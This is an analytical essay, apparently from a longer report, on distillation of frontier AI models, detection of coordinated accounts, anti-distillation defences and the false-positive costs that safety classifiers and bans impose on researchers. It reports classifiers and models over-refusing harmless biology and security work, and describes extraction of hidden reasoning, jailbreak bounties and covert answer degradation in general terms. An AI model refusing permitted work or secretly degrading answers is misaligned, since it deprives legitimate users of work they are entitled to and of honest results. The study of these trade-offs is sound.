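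The method works best for finding the rest of a group when some of its accounts are already known. Given a fifth of the accounts in a group, it ranked the remaining ones with an AUC between 0.92 and 1.00 within 20 minutes, for several kinds of group. One test ranked them among up to 3,069 real accounts on a commercial service. The method failed to find certain planted groups in that service's traffic when it had no known accounts to start from. Khilar recorded 68 predictions before running the experiments, and 52 of them held.

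One of the groups that the method completed so well was an ordinary company spreading one queue of work across ten of its own API keys. Khilar says that such a company looks exactly like a campaign, and concludes that timing can show that accounts share machinery but not why they share it. The essay-marking company could therefore match a campaign on volume, templates, grading and timing at once. A real name, a working payment card and a product that someone can look up should clear it.

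### The February 2026 campaigns

Anthropic published its accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax on 23 February 2026. The three campaigns differed in size, in aim and in how Anthropic traced them.

| Developer | Exchanges | What the traffic sought | Evidence for naming the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, rewording of politically sensitive questions | metadata that led to specific researchers |
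| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use | metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product plans |

The roughly 24,000 accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each. A programmer using a coding assistant can make that many in an ordinary week or two, so a limit on individual accounts would have missed much of this traffic or caught many innocent customers.

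The accounts attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. Some of their prompts asked for uncontroversial versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train a model to steer conversations away from them. Moonshot's campaign used hundreds of accounts of different types over several access routes, which made it harder to recognise as one operation. Later in the campaign, Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

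Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, the campaign moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also adopt new models, but a business with a working product usually tests a replacement before moving that much traffic. The quick switch is consistent with collecting examples from the strongest available model, though it would be weak evidence without the metadata.

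Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China, so the developers used resellers. Anthropic calls the resellers' networks of fraudulent accounts "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one it bans. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

Distillation through these networks has since become harder to detect. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), some resellers save their customers' conversations without permission and sell them to AI developers. A developer that buys these transcripts doesn't have to send the provider any requests. The traffic comes from people asking their own questions, so it need not show any of the usual signs of distillation. Anthropic also found, according to the article, that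 DeepSeek and Xiaomi, like Moonshot, fed conversations with their own users into Claude. Those prompts would also have been as varied as ordinary use.

In response to the February campaigns, Anthropic built classifiers for distillation and coordinated accounts, shared technical indicators with other companies and the authorities, and tightened checks on the education, security-research and start-up accounts that resellers often exploited. It later reported much more traffic. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba that summer peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. This growth doesn't prove that the February measures failed, because better detection also raises the count.

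### The other accusers

OpenAI and Google made similar accusations that February. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation and had used third-party routers that disguised where their requests came from. Google's threat researchers described attempts to extract Gemini's abilities and said that such attacks had increased over the previous year. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had already seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

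That September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies say the companies took billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They advise US providers to watch for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large business. A start-up whose product succeeds on its first day would also show at least the last two signs.

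### What outsiders can check

The logs are private, so nobody outside the companies can confirm the number of exchanges or who was behind the accounts. Several accusers agree, which is some evidence for their claims. But the American developers' claims aren't fully independent, because the companies share a commercial interest and Anthropic says industry partners corroborated some of its attributions.

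The dates in the advisory are among the few details that anyone can check, and they don't fit the models it names. It says that DeepSeek drew on models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. Perhaps the agencies gave the wrong period and the rest is right, but the mistake is odd when readers have to trust the agencies about evidence they can't see.

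The advisory also says MiniMax's engineers used Claude Code for ordinary programming. That breaks Anthropic's access rules, but it isn't distillation unless MiniMax trained on the results. A count of all exchanges from a developer's accounts may therefore overstate how much training data the developer collected.

The accused companies have said little in reply. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article on the February accusations, includes no response from the three companies. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials, in talks that July, had defended distillation as a standard technique. That defence does not address the accusations about false identities and stolen cards.

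### How much the copied data was worth

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the February total. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that the three campaigns totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of them from MiniMax's campaign. It also warns that volume is a crude measure and that training on copied data can make the student model worse.

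A small amount of data can help if it is well chosen. In earlier work that Khilar cites, a tiny model gained 10.4 percentage points on a test of school mathematics after training on 3,000 questions and answers from a stronger model. This result doesn't carry over directly to a leading developer's model, which is far larger and has already learned school mathematics, but it shows why a low count alone doesn't prove that the data had little value. The value of grading is even harder to judge by volume, because a grade may take only a few tokens yet influence what a model learns from a long attempt at a problem.

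Anthropic has measured how much more a student model gains from Claude's full reasoning than from summaries of it. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The comparison doesn't measure how much either student gained from Claude overall, and Anthropic's student models may not resemble those of the accused developers.

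Reuters quoted an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have closed part of the gap, while two people who know the Chinese developers called it one of several factors. Just Security argues for sanctions but concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the gain from any one campaign, which depends on the ability targeted and how well the developer uses the data. It is hard to credit this campaign with much of DeepSeek's success because DeepSeek's share of it was small, although OpenAI and the US agencies say the company also copied at other times and from other models.

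### The contract and the law

Distillation is common and legal, and a licence can allow customers to do it too. The contract determines whether a customer's use is allowed. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that using Claude to develop competing models violates its terms of service. The same 10,000 answers could train a competing model or help a company test its own software, and the provider could not tell which from the log until a competing product appeared.

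It is less clear whether breaking that term is also a crime. Just Security notes that courts have not yet settled whether a model's collected outputs can count as trade secrets. It considers charges of unauthorised access a more direct fit, because the campaigns used fraudulent credentials to get around restrictions. In May 2025, a witness before Congress recommended new laws against intentional distillation that violates terms of service, which suggests that existing law does not plainly cover it.

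Critics object to this complaint coming from companies that trained their own models on other people's work. Lichtenberg points out that in September 2025 Anthropic settled a lawsuit by authors who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. The settlement was $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The comparison is fair with regard to training on unlicensed material, and it weakens any claim that copying outputs is obviously theft. It has no bearing on whether the campaigns happened, or on the people whose cards and conversations the resellers took.

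### Countermeasures and who pays for them

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this figure measures the number of reasoning tokens extracted. It doesn't cover ordinary answers, and it can't include extraction that Anthropic fails to notice.

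Most of these methods protect the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. Customers normally see only a summary, but distillers had found prompts that revealed the original reasoning. According to 许, under the new restrictions, API accounts opened after 31 August 2026 can't edit the earlier conversation they send to certain models, and older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones. Two-stage classifiers block attempts to extract reasoning, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after they began distilling.

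These measures also burden honest customers. Some developers had to rewrite software that edited past conversations. A customer who repeatedly sets off the classifier gets tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that a safeguard blocks if the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, so a customer whom the classifier blocks by mistake pays for an answer that never arrives. Summaries also make it harder for customers to check how the model reached a conclusion.

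Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens. That is a reason to take its concern seriously, since accepting the traffic would have been more profitable in the short run. Anthropic also warns that distillers can move to a less protected model.

#### Answers that are harder to learn from

A provider could instead show the reasoning but alter it so that a student learns less. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, a paper from 2026, states the aim as two conditions:

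(student's accuracy with the original reasoning) − (student's accuracy with the rewritten reasoning) > δ

(teacher's original accuracy) − (teacher's accuracy after rewriting) ≤ ε.

The teacher is the provider's model, δ is a large margin and ε is a small one. If δ is 10 points and ε is 2, a method passes when its rewriting lowers a student's score from 60% to 45% and the teacher's score from 82% to 81%, because the student's 15-point drop is larger than δ and the teacher's 1-point drop is smaller than ε.

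A defence against copying might pass an accuracy test while giving customers nonsensical reasoning, because accuracy usually depends only on the final answer. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows this problem in Antidistillation Sampling, a method that changes the probability of each next token to favour text that is plausible but less useful for training a student model. The final answers stay correct but the reasoning before them gets worse, so someone using the model to learn calculus would get the right answer with a poor explanation.

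*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman and Choraria, 2026) also found that altered reasoning often contains visible faults, such as broken grammar and chains of repetition, which make users trust it less. Their method removes important steps whose content is redundant, so that the text stays readable. It consistently hindered distillation in their tests, but the student models had only 1 to 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that a model learns). The method in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the displayed reasoning while trying to keep all its information, which the researchers checked partly by asking people. It weakened student models with up to 32 billion parameters.

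Results like these may be too optimistic, because real distillers can adapt to a defence. *The Distillation Game* (2026) compares student models that train on altered reasoning as it is with students that adapt to the alteration. Adapting gained a student 11.92 percentage points against one defence and 7.70 against another. With the second defence in place, the teacher's accuracy was 78%. The paper argues that evaluations should also measure how readable the text is for human users and how much it costs to generate.

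The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Anthropic has announced hidden changes for a related purpose. In June 2026, Willison quoted its plan to make Claude Fable 5 less effective for people using it to develop competing models, without telling them. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but said its safeguards against distillation would be visible. If a provider secretly gives slightly worse answers to a customer it wrongly suspects, the customer may build a product on them and the mistake could go unnoticed by everyone, whereas a customer who gets an error message can complain or go elsewhere.

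#### Answers that carry a mark

Marking answers would do less damage. The provider follows a secret rule that favours some words over others, by too little for a reader to notice. A student model trained on enough marked text can learn to favour the same words, and anyone who knows the rule can test for this.

These marks could give outsiders some evidence, since many Chinese developers publish their models. The provider would have to share the marking rule with an independent tester, and the marks would have to survive any changes the distiller made to the text before training. Even then, a match would show only that the model had learned from marked answers, which honest customers might have posted online.

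## How many of the flagged users are innocent?

Most of the users an automated system initially flags are probably innocent. Later checks can greatly reduce that share, but it is hard to tell how much they do in practice, because providers mostly publish error rates for blocked requests, and closing an account is a separate decision with its own errors.

### Why rare misuse produces false alarms

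A detector's true-positive rate is the share of malicious accounts that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are malicious. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) calls the share of flagged accounts that are innocent the false discovery rate. This rate is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate because both count innocent accounts that were flagged, but the false discovery rate divides that count by all flagged accounts, while the false-positive rate divides it by all innocent accounts.

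Precision also depends on the base rate b, the share of all accounts that are malicious. Bayes' rule gives the connection:

precision = (true-positive rate × b) / (true-positive rate × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b)).

Suppose that a service has 10 million accounts and 1,000 of them are malicious, so b is 0.0001. A detector catches 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. That makes 950 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, and

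precision = 950 / (950 + 9,999) ≈ 9%.

The detector works well, but most of the users it flags are innocent because malicious accounts are so rare. A flag multiplies the odds that an account is malicious by 950 (0.95 divided by 0.001), but those odds start at 1 to 9,999. If half of the accounts were malicious, as in many laboratory tests, the same detector would have a precision of 99.9%. *Censorship Resistance* (2014) makes the same point about governments that filter internet traffic. Once the false-positive rate is as large as the share of traffic the censor is looking for, much or nearly all of what the filter selects is innocent. In the example above, the false-positive rate is ten times the share of accounts that are malicious.

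A second check can remove most of the false flags. If it keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones, 855 malicious and about 100 innocent accounts remain, and precision rises to about 90%. But the two checks together miss 145 of the 1,000 abusers, and the provider has to examine about 10,000 innocent accounts to find the 855. If employees do the second check, they read those innocent customers' conversations.

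The 1% figure assumes that the second check is no more likely to flag an innocent account because the first one did. Suppose instead that 1,000 of the 9,999 innocent accounts belong to toxicologists, whose ordinary work resembles the dangerous use that both checks are meant to detect, and that the second check keeps half of these accounts and 1% of the rest. About 590 innocent accounts then remain, around 500 of which belong to toxicologists, and precision is 59%.

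### Error rates for blocked requests

The best-documented detectors are Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. An early prototype, tuned mainly for robustness, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version refused about 1.74%. Another, aimed only at chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could be roughly 0.2 to 0.55 points, allowing for sampling error alone.

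In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a two-stage successor alongside real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. A probe, which reads the model's internal activations as it writes, sent about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and together they flagged 0.05% of queries. The paper compares this with the earlier 0.38%, but that figure is a share of conversations, each of which can contain many queries. When the researchers rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073% of production queries. Much of the apparent improvement therefore seems to come from tuning and differences in measurement.

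The 0.05% includes any correct flags, so we can't tell from it what share of flags are correct. If one query in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught them all, one flag in five would be correct, falling to one in 50 if only one query in 100,000 were harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues offer some evidence on whether two stages make the same mistakes. The probe's scores agreed less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which is useful when combining two checks. But the researchers measured this on attempted jailbreaks, so it mainly bears on attacks that both stages might miss. On harmless scientific requests, they found the probe had a higher flag rate.

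OpenAI has published precision figures for the monitoring of ChatGPT agent, an assistant that browses the web and uses software. The first stage only picks out conversations about biology. On a test set meant to represent production traffic, it had a true-positive rate of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. The second stage, a reasoning model that looks for dangerous biology, had a true-positive rate of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% on deliberately difficult examples, so more than a third of its flags were wrong. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to catch more. Precision on real traffic could be lower because dangerous requests are rarer there, or higher because most innocent biology questions are easier to recognise than those in the test.

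Newer safeguards cover more subjects, including cybersecurity. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic said it had tuned them conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. A blocked request usually goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defends this trade-off, arguing that the realistic alternative was for everyone to use the older model all the time.

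Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the next version, Fable 5.1, had fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5. To compare the models on defensive security work, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic and used an AI model to judge which sessions were purely defensive. Using an AI grader allows a large-scale comparison, but the grader may make the same mistakes as the classifier.

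The number of false positives also depends on how they are defined. Anthropic counts only uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Fable 5.1 blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. This also blocks defenders who have a good reason to search these programs, and those blocks count as correct. Some of the improvement over Fable 5 came from Anthropic changing its rules to allow the same search in source code.

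OpenAI's latest models show how catching more misuse can lower precision. In a test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. If one biology request in 1,000 were harmful, precision at these rates would be about 6% for the old model and 2% for the new one. OpenAI could still be right to prefer the new one, since a missed weapons request may do far more damage than dozens of unnecessary refusals.

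### From a blocked request to a banned account

A small error rate per request can become a large one per account. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of innocent requests at random, someone who sends 2,000 of them has a 63% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰⁰). A provider that banned people on the first flag would lose most of its busiest customers. If it waited for five flags, the chance of banning this user would fall to about 0.4%.

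Waiting is much less effective for people whose ordinary work triggers false flags. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of a biologist's requests, the biologist gets about 20 flags in the same 2,000 requests and looks like a persistent offender.

Providers therefore have reason to use milder measures first. Before suspending or banning a user, OpenAI may send a warning, apply stricter blocking to the account, or invite the user to apply for vetted access. It calls action against whole accounts "a coarse tool" in fields where the same knowledge is useful for both attack and defence.

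Before releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI tested its system for banning accounts by sending its hired attackers' traffic through the normal process for two days. Every active attacker ended up in the queue for human review, and OpenAI's staff banned the accounts. This is good evidence that the process catches people who persistently ask for dangerous biology. But the test doesn't measure how often the process would ban an innocent biologist, because everyone in it was playing an attacker.

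Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals for real bans. The figures below come from its *Platform Security* (2025), a later report on the second half of 2025, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The last column is calculated from these figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
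| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports a still lower total of 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025. The company then described the bans as responses to violations of its usage policy. Its more recent descriptions add breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported regions, so the older and newer totals may not count the same things. The totals also don't separate bans by reason. Someone who signed up from an unsupported region counts the same as someone who asked for help with a weapon, so the eightfold rise in 2026 could come from either kind of case.

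### Why few reversals don't mean few mistakes

Anthropic reversed only 0.4% of the number of bans it imposed in the first half of 2026. It would be a mistake to read this as an error rate of 0.4%, because a wrongful ban appears in the figure only if the person appeals and the appeal succeeds. If every reversal corrects a mistake, then

reversals = wrongful bans × share of those people who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed.

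The published figures don't show how many bans were wrongful, because that depends on how many wrongly banned people appeal and how often they succeed. If half of them appeal and 80% of those succeed, the 42,000 reversals imply 105,000 wrongful bans, or 0.9% of all bans. If only 5% appeal and half of those succeed, the reversals imply about 1.7 million wrongful bans, or 15%.

Innocent users may not appeal a ban because they can open a new account or switch to a competitor. Some may not know what they supposedly did wrong. Anthropic says users must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. Those who do appeal must persuade the company that banned them, which may review the same records that led to the mistake. Some guilty users also appeal, which lowers the success rate without making the original bans more accurate.

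Applying the 10.6% success rate to all bans would also be unreliable. It would give about 1.2 million mistakes, but people who know they are innocent are probably more likely to appeal than operators of thousands of disposable accounts. The success rate rose from 3.3% to 10.6% while the share of banned accounts that led to an appeal stayed at about 3.5%, so either a larger share of the people who appealed had been banned by mistake or Anthropic became more willing to admit its mistakes. The comparison is also imprecise because an appeal may concern a ban from an earlier period.

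### Who gets flagged by mistake

False positives cluster around certain subjects. If all of the roughly 10,000 false flags in the earlier example fell on a group that made up 1% of accounts, about one in ten members of that group would be falsely flagged, even though the overall false-positive rate would still be 0.1%.

Sharma and colleagues report that their chemical-weapons classifiers raised false positives more noticeably on chemistry-related questions than on ordinary traffic. A working chemist could therefore infer very little about their own false-positive rate from the 0.38-point increase on ordinary conversations.

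A small outside test found that Fable 5's safeguards blocked harmless questions far more often in some subjects than in others. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* put 120 harmless questions to the model, 15 from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for AI models. The safeguards blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 in virology, nine in college chemistry and eight in college medicine. They blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. With 15 questions per subject, the exact percentages mean little, though the biology result is unlikely to be chance. Anthropic can also retune the classifier at any time.

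How often harmless requests are refused also depends on the model. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for genetic designs, gave several Claude models both harmless biological sequences and sequences for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to engage with 37.6% of the harmless ones, Claude Opus 4.8 with 6.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5 with none. Haiku declined none of the toxins either, so it was no better at telling them apart, whereas Opus declined 76.4% of the toxins. These refusals came from the models themselves and would affect a customer's account only if the provider counted refused requests against the customer.

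Security work raises the same difficulty, because people have to find a flaw before they can either fix it or exploit it. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 still blocks more defensive coding than Opus 5. Researchers in these fields can have their work interrupted or lose their accounts because of false alarms.

The evidence is much thinner for other groups. People who share a network or a reseller with an abuser are at greater risk of being wrongly flagged wherever a provider links accounts, but no provider publishes its error rate for such links. A classifier trained mostly on English may also misread slang or technical terms in other languages. The published rates for real traffic average over all languages, so they can't confirm or rule this out.

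Anthropic has used Clio to look for errors in its classifiers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes what share of its bans are correct, what share of flagged accounts a person reviews before a ban, or error rates by country, language or occupation. Anthropic publishes a separate report on moderation and complaints under the European Union's Digital Services Act, but it covers only certain features of Claude.ai. API customers have no published figure for the chance of losing an account by mistake.

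## What do false alarms and access rules cost legitimate researchers?

On 21 October 2026, a security researcher known online as @log4j posted about reverse engineering a Samsung television (working out what its software does without the source code). Two days later, OpenAI closed the researcher's account for "cyber abuse", and the researcher lost about $500 of credit. The researcher had used OpenAI's models for the analysis but denied using them to build an attack. On 3 November, OpenAI restored the account and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it, according to *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

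This case is unusually clear because the provider admitted its mistake. Many other complaints about blocks and bans rest on the researcher's word alone.

### Why research looks like abuse

Someone looking for a flaw in their own television may send a model the same requests as someone planning to break into other people's televisions. OpenAI forbids security work "without proper authorization", but a conversation doesn't show who owns a device or what a client has agreed to. A criminal can give the model the same assurances as a researcher. The attackers in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 presented their tasks to Claude as defensive work.

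Red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, is harder to defend under the rules because its aim is to produce forbidden output. A red-teamer who gets a model to write hate speech has found a weakness by breaking the rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited jailbreaks and similar ways around safeguards. The companies often claimed to support independent research but didn't make clear when they would allow it. Red-teamers also tend to try many variations of a prompt, a pattern that providers look for across requests.

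Biologists can trigger misuse classifiers without breaking any rule. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 catch requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design in general, even when they are probably innocent, because harmful requests are hard to tell from beneficial ones. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with two examples. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom.

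Studies that query a model at scale can look like extraction. A linguist who sends 100,000 near-identical prompts to test for bias against certain dialects breaks no obvious rule, but the traffic is heavy, narrow and repetitive, like that of someone distilling the model. Training on the answers is riskier. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's commercial terms, which prohibit customers from using the service to build a competing product, including by training competing AI models, or to "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services". A university group that trains a small student model to test a defence against distillation isn't selling anything, but it trains on the model's outputs as a competitor would, and the quoted clause makes no exception for research. An attack that recovers part of a model, such as the one by Carlini and colleagues, more clearly falls under the ban on reverse engineering.

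### Blocked work and closed accounts

By early 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney, which had suspended the most accounts among these cases. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. The exception was the artist Reid Southen, whose account Midjourney suspended repeatedly, without warning or explanation, after he reported that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". Southen is a co-author of the paper, so this is partly first-hand testimony. Suspensions without refunds can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

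In April 2026, security researchers found that Claude Code had begun refusing vulnerability analysis and the development of exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), although it had helped with both only days before (PiunikaWeb, 2026). One of them, Tim Becker, tried to resume several sessions and got the same error every time. The error linked to the application for Anthropic's vetting programme. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes getting approval a few days after applying. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a block in the morning and approval the same afternoon. These are only two cases, but they suggest that the programme helped some people soon after a block.

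The television case was one of many that autumn. People were using coding agents with a tool called Reverse Engineer Anything to study the software in their televisions or the network protocols of their 3D printers. Koebler (2026) collected their complaints in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* in November. According to VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026), a summary of that article, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had been reporting bans since 12 October. Two weeks later, an OpenAI engineer said most of the blocks were accidental and the company was working on the problem. @log4j got the account back eight days after that.

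Claude users reported refusals but no bans. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* that neither company officially prohibits reverse engineering. In Claude Code, a flagged security request to a Fable model or Opus 5.5 moves the whole session to the older Opus 4.8 until the user switches back. This is inconvenient but does far less damage than an account ban, which also stops all the researcher's other work with the model.

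Governments can also cut researchers off. In June 2026, the US government briefly restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related Anthropic model. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking it to reverse the decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They feared the order would weaken the country's defences by taking good tools away from the people who find and fix flaws.

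#### Limits the user can't see

AI researchers had a different complaint that month, about the hidden limits on Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). It would now visibly redirect flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and give API customers a reason for the refusal.

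Anthropic hid the limits for a practical reason. Outsiders can probe a visible safeguard for gaps, so it takes longer to make robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. But a researcher measuring how well Fable 5 does AI research might have published a score that was too low, with no way of finding out that it was wrong.

#### How often it happens

The most useful measurement is Anthropic's, on biology queries. The company launched Fable 5 with almost all of them blocked, knowing that this would produce many false positives. In August 2026, it announced that a retrained classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests.

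This figure doesn't show how many of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes. It also covers everyone who asks about biology, and most of the improvement Anthropic describes is for health questions, education and clinical work. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. The average can therefore drop a lot while researchers see little change.

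The published cases don't show how often researchers are banned or suspended. Longpre et al. drew their observations from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and they warn that this sample leaves out people who decided not to do such research. The 2026 cases probably overrepresent people with an audience, because journalists are unlikely to hear about a complaint that nobody shares.

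A complete count of suspensions would still miss some of the harm to legitimate research. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who choose less sensitive problems for fear of losing their accounts, or who share their findings only with a few close contacts. The provider takes no action in these cases, so nothing unusual appears in its records.

### Promises not to punish research

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers make two voluntary promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue good-faith researchers who follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. In the United States, it would cover claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which deals with unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which deals with getting around technical protections on copyrighted works. In return, researchers would test only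 the systems in scope, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Researchers who test a model can face legal trouble. When The New York Times sued OpenAI, the company alleged that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking. A safe harbour wouldn't remove all the risk, because a company can't waive criminal law. Someone who tests whether an image model will produce illegal pictures could still commit a crime if it does.

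A legal safe harbour should place little burden on an honest company, because it protects only people who keep to the rules, and a court can examine their conduct afterwards. But it gives researchers much less protection if the company alone decides who acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision in their existing protections for security research.

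The second promise, a technical safe harbour, is that the company will make all reasonable efforts not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers. This is harder to keep, because monitoring software has to act before anyone has established who is honest. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or a public body such as the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource could approve researchers in advance and give them API keys that trace back to the institution, which would be responsible for any misuse. Their alternative is for the company to offer a transparent appeal after a suspension, ideally with independent reviewers. The researcher would still be without the account during the appeal, a wait of 11 days in the television case.

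#### What companies have adopted

An early draft of the paper prompted OpenAI to widen its legal protection to cover academic work on the safety of models and research into their vulnerabilities. Cohere allowed stress testing and adversarial attacks on its API but made no explicit legal promise, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Stanford HAI concluded in a policy brief on the paper that none of the seven developers examined offered comprehensive protection. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) then made the case to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, arguing that Congress encourages protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

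In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws), published a standard authorisation that companies can offer to people who test their AI systems. According to CyberScoop, it builds on the US Justice Department's 2022 decision not to prosecute good-faith security research, and also covers unintended behaviour by AI models. This could settle the legal question at any company that adopts it, but it wouldn't by itself stop a classifier from flagging a tester's account.

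Anthropic has its own bounty for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many questions. It invited researchers from an earlier round and let other experienced red-teamers apply for an invitation. The bounty gives outsiders a reason and an approved way to attack the safeguards, but only those Anthropic selects can take part.

### Access by application

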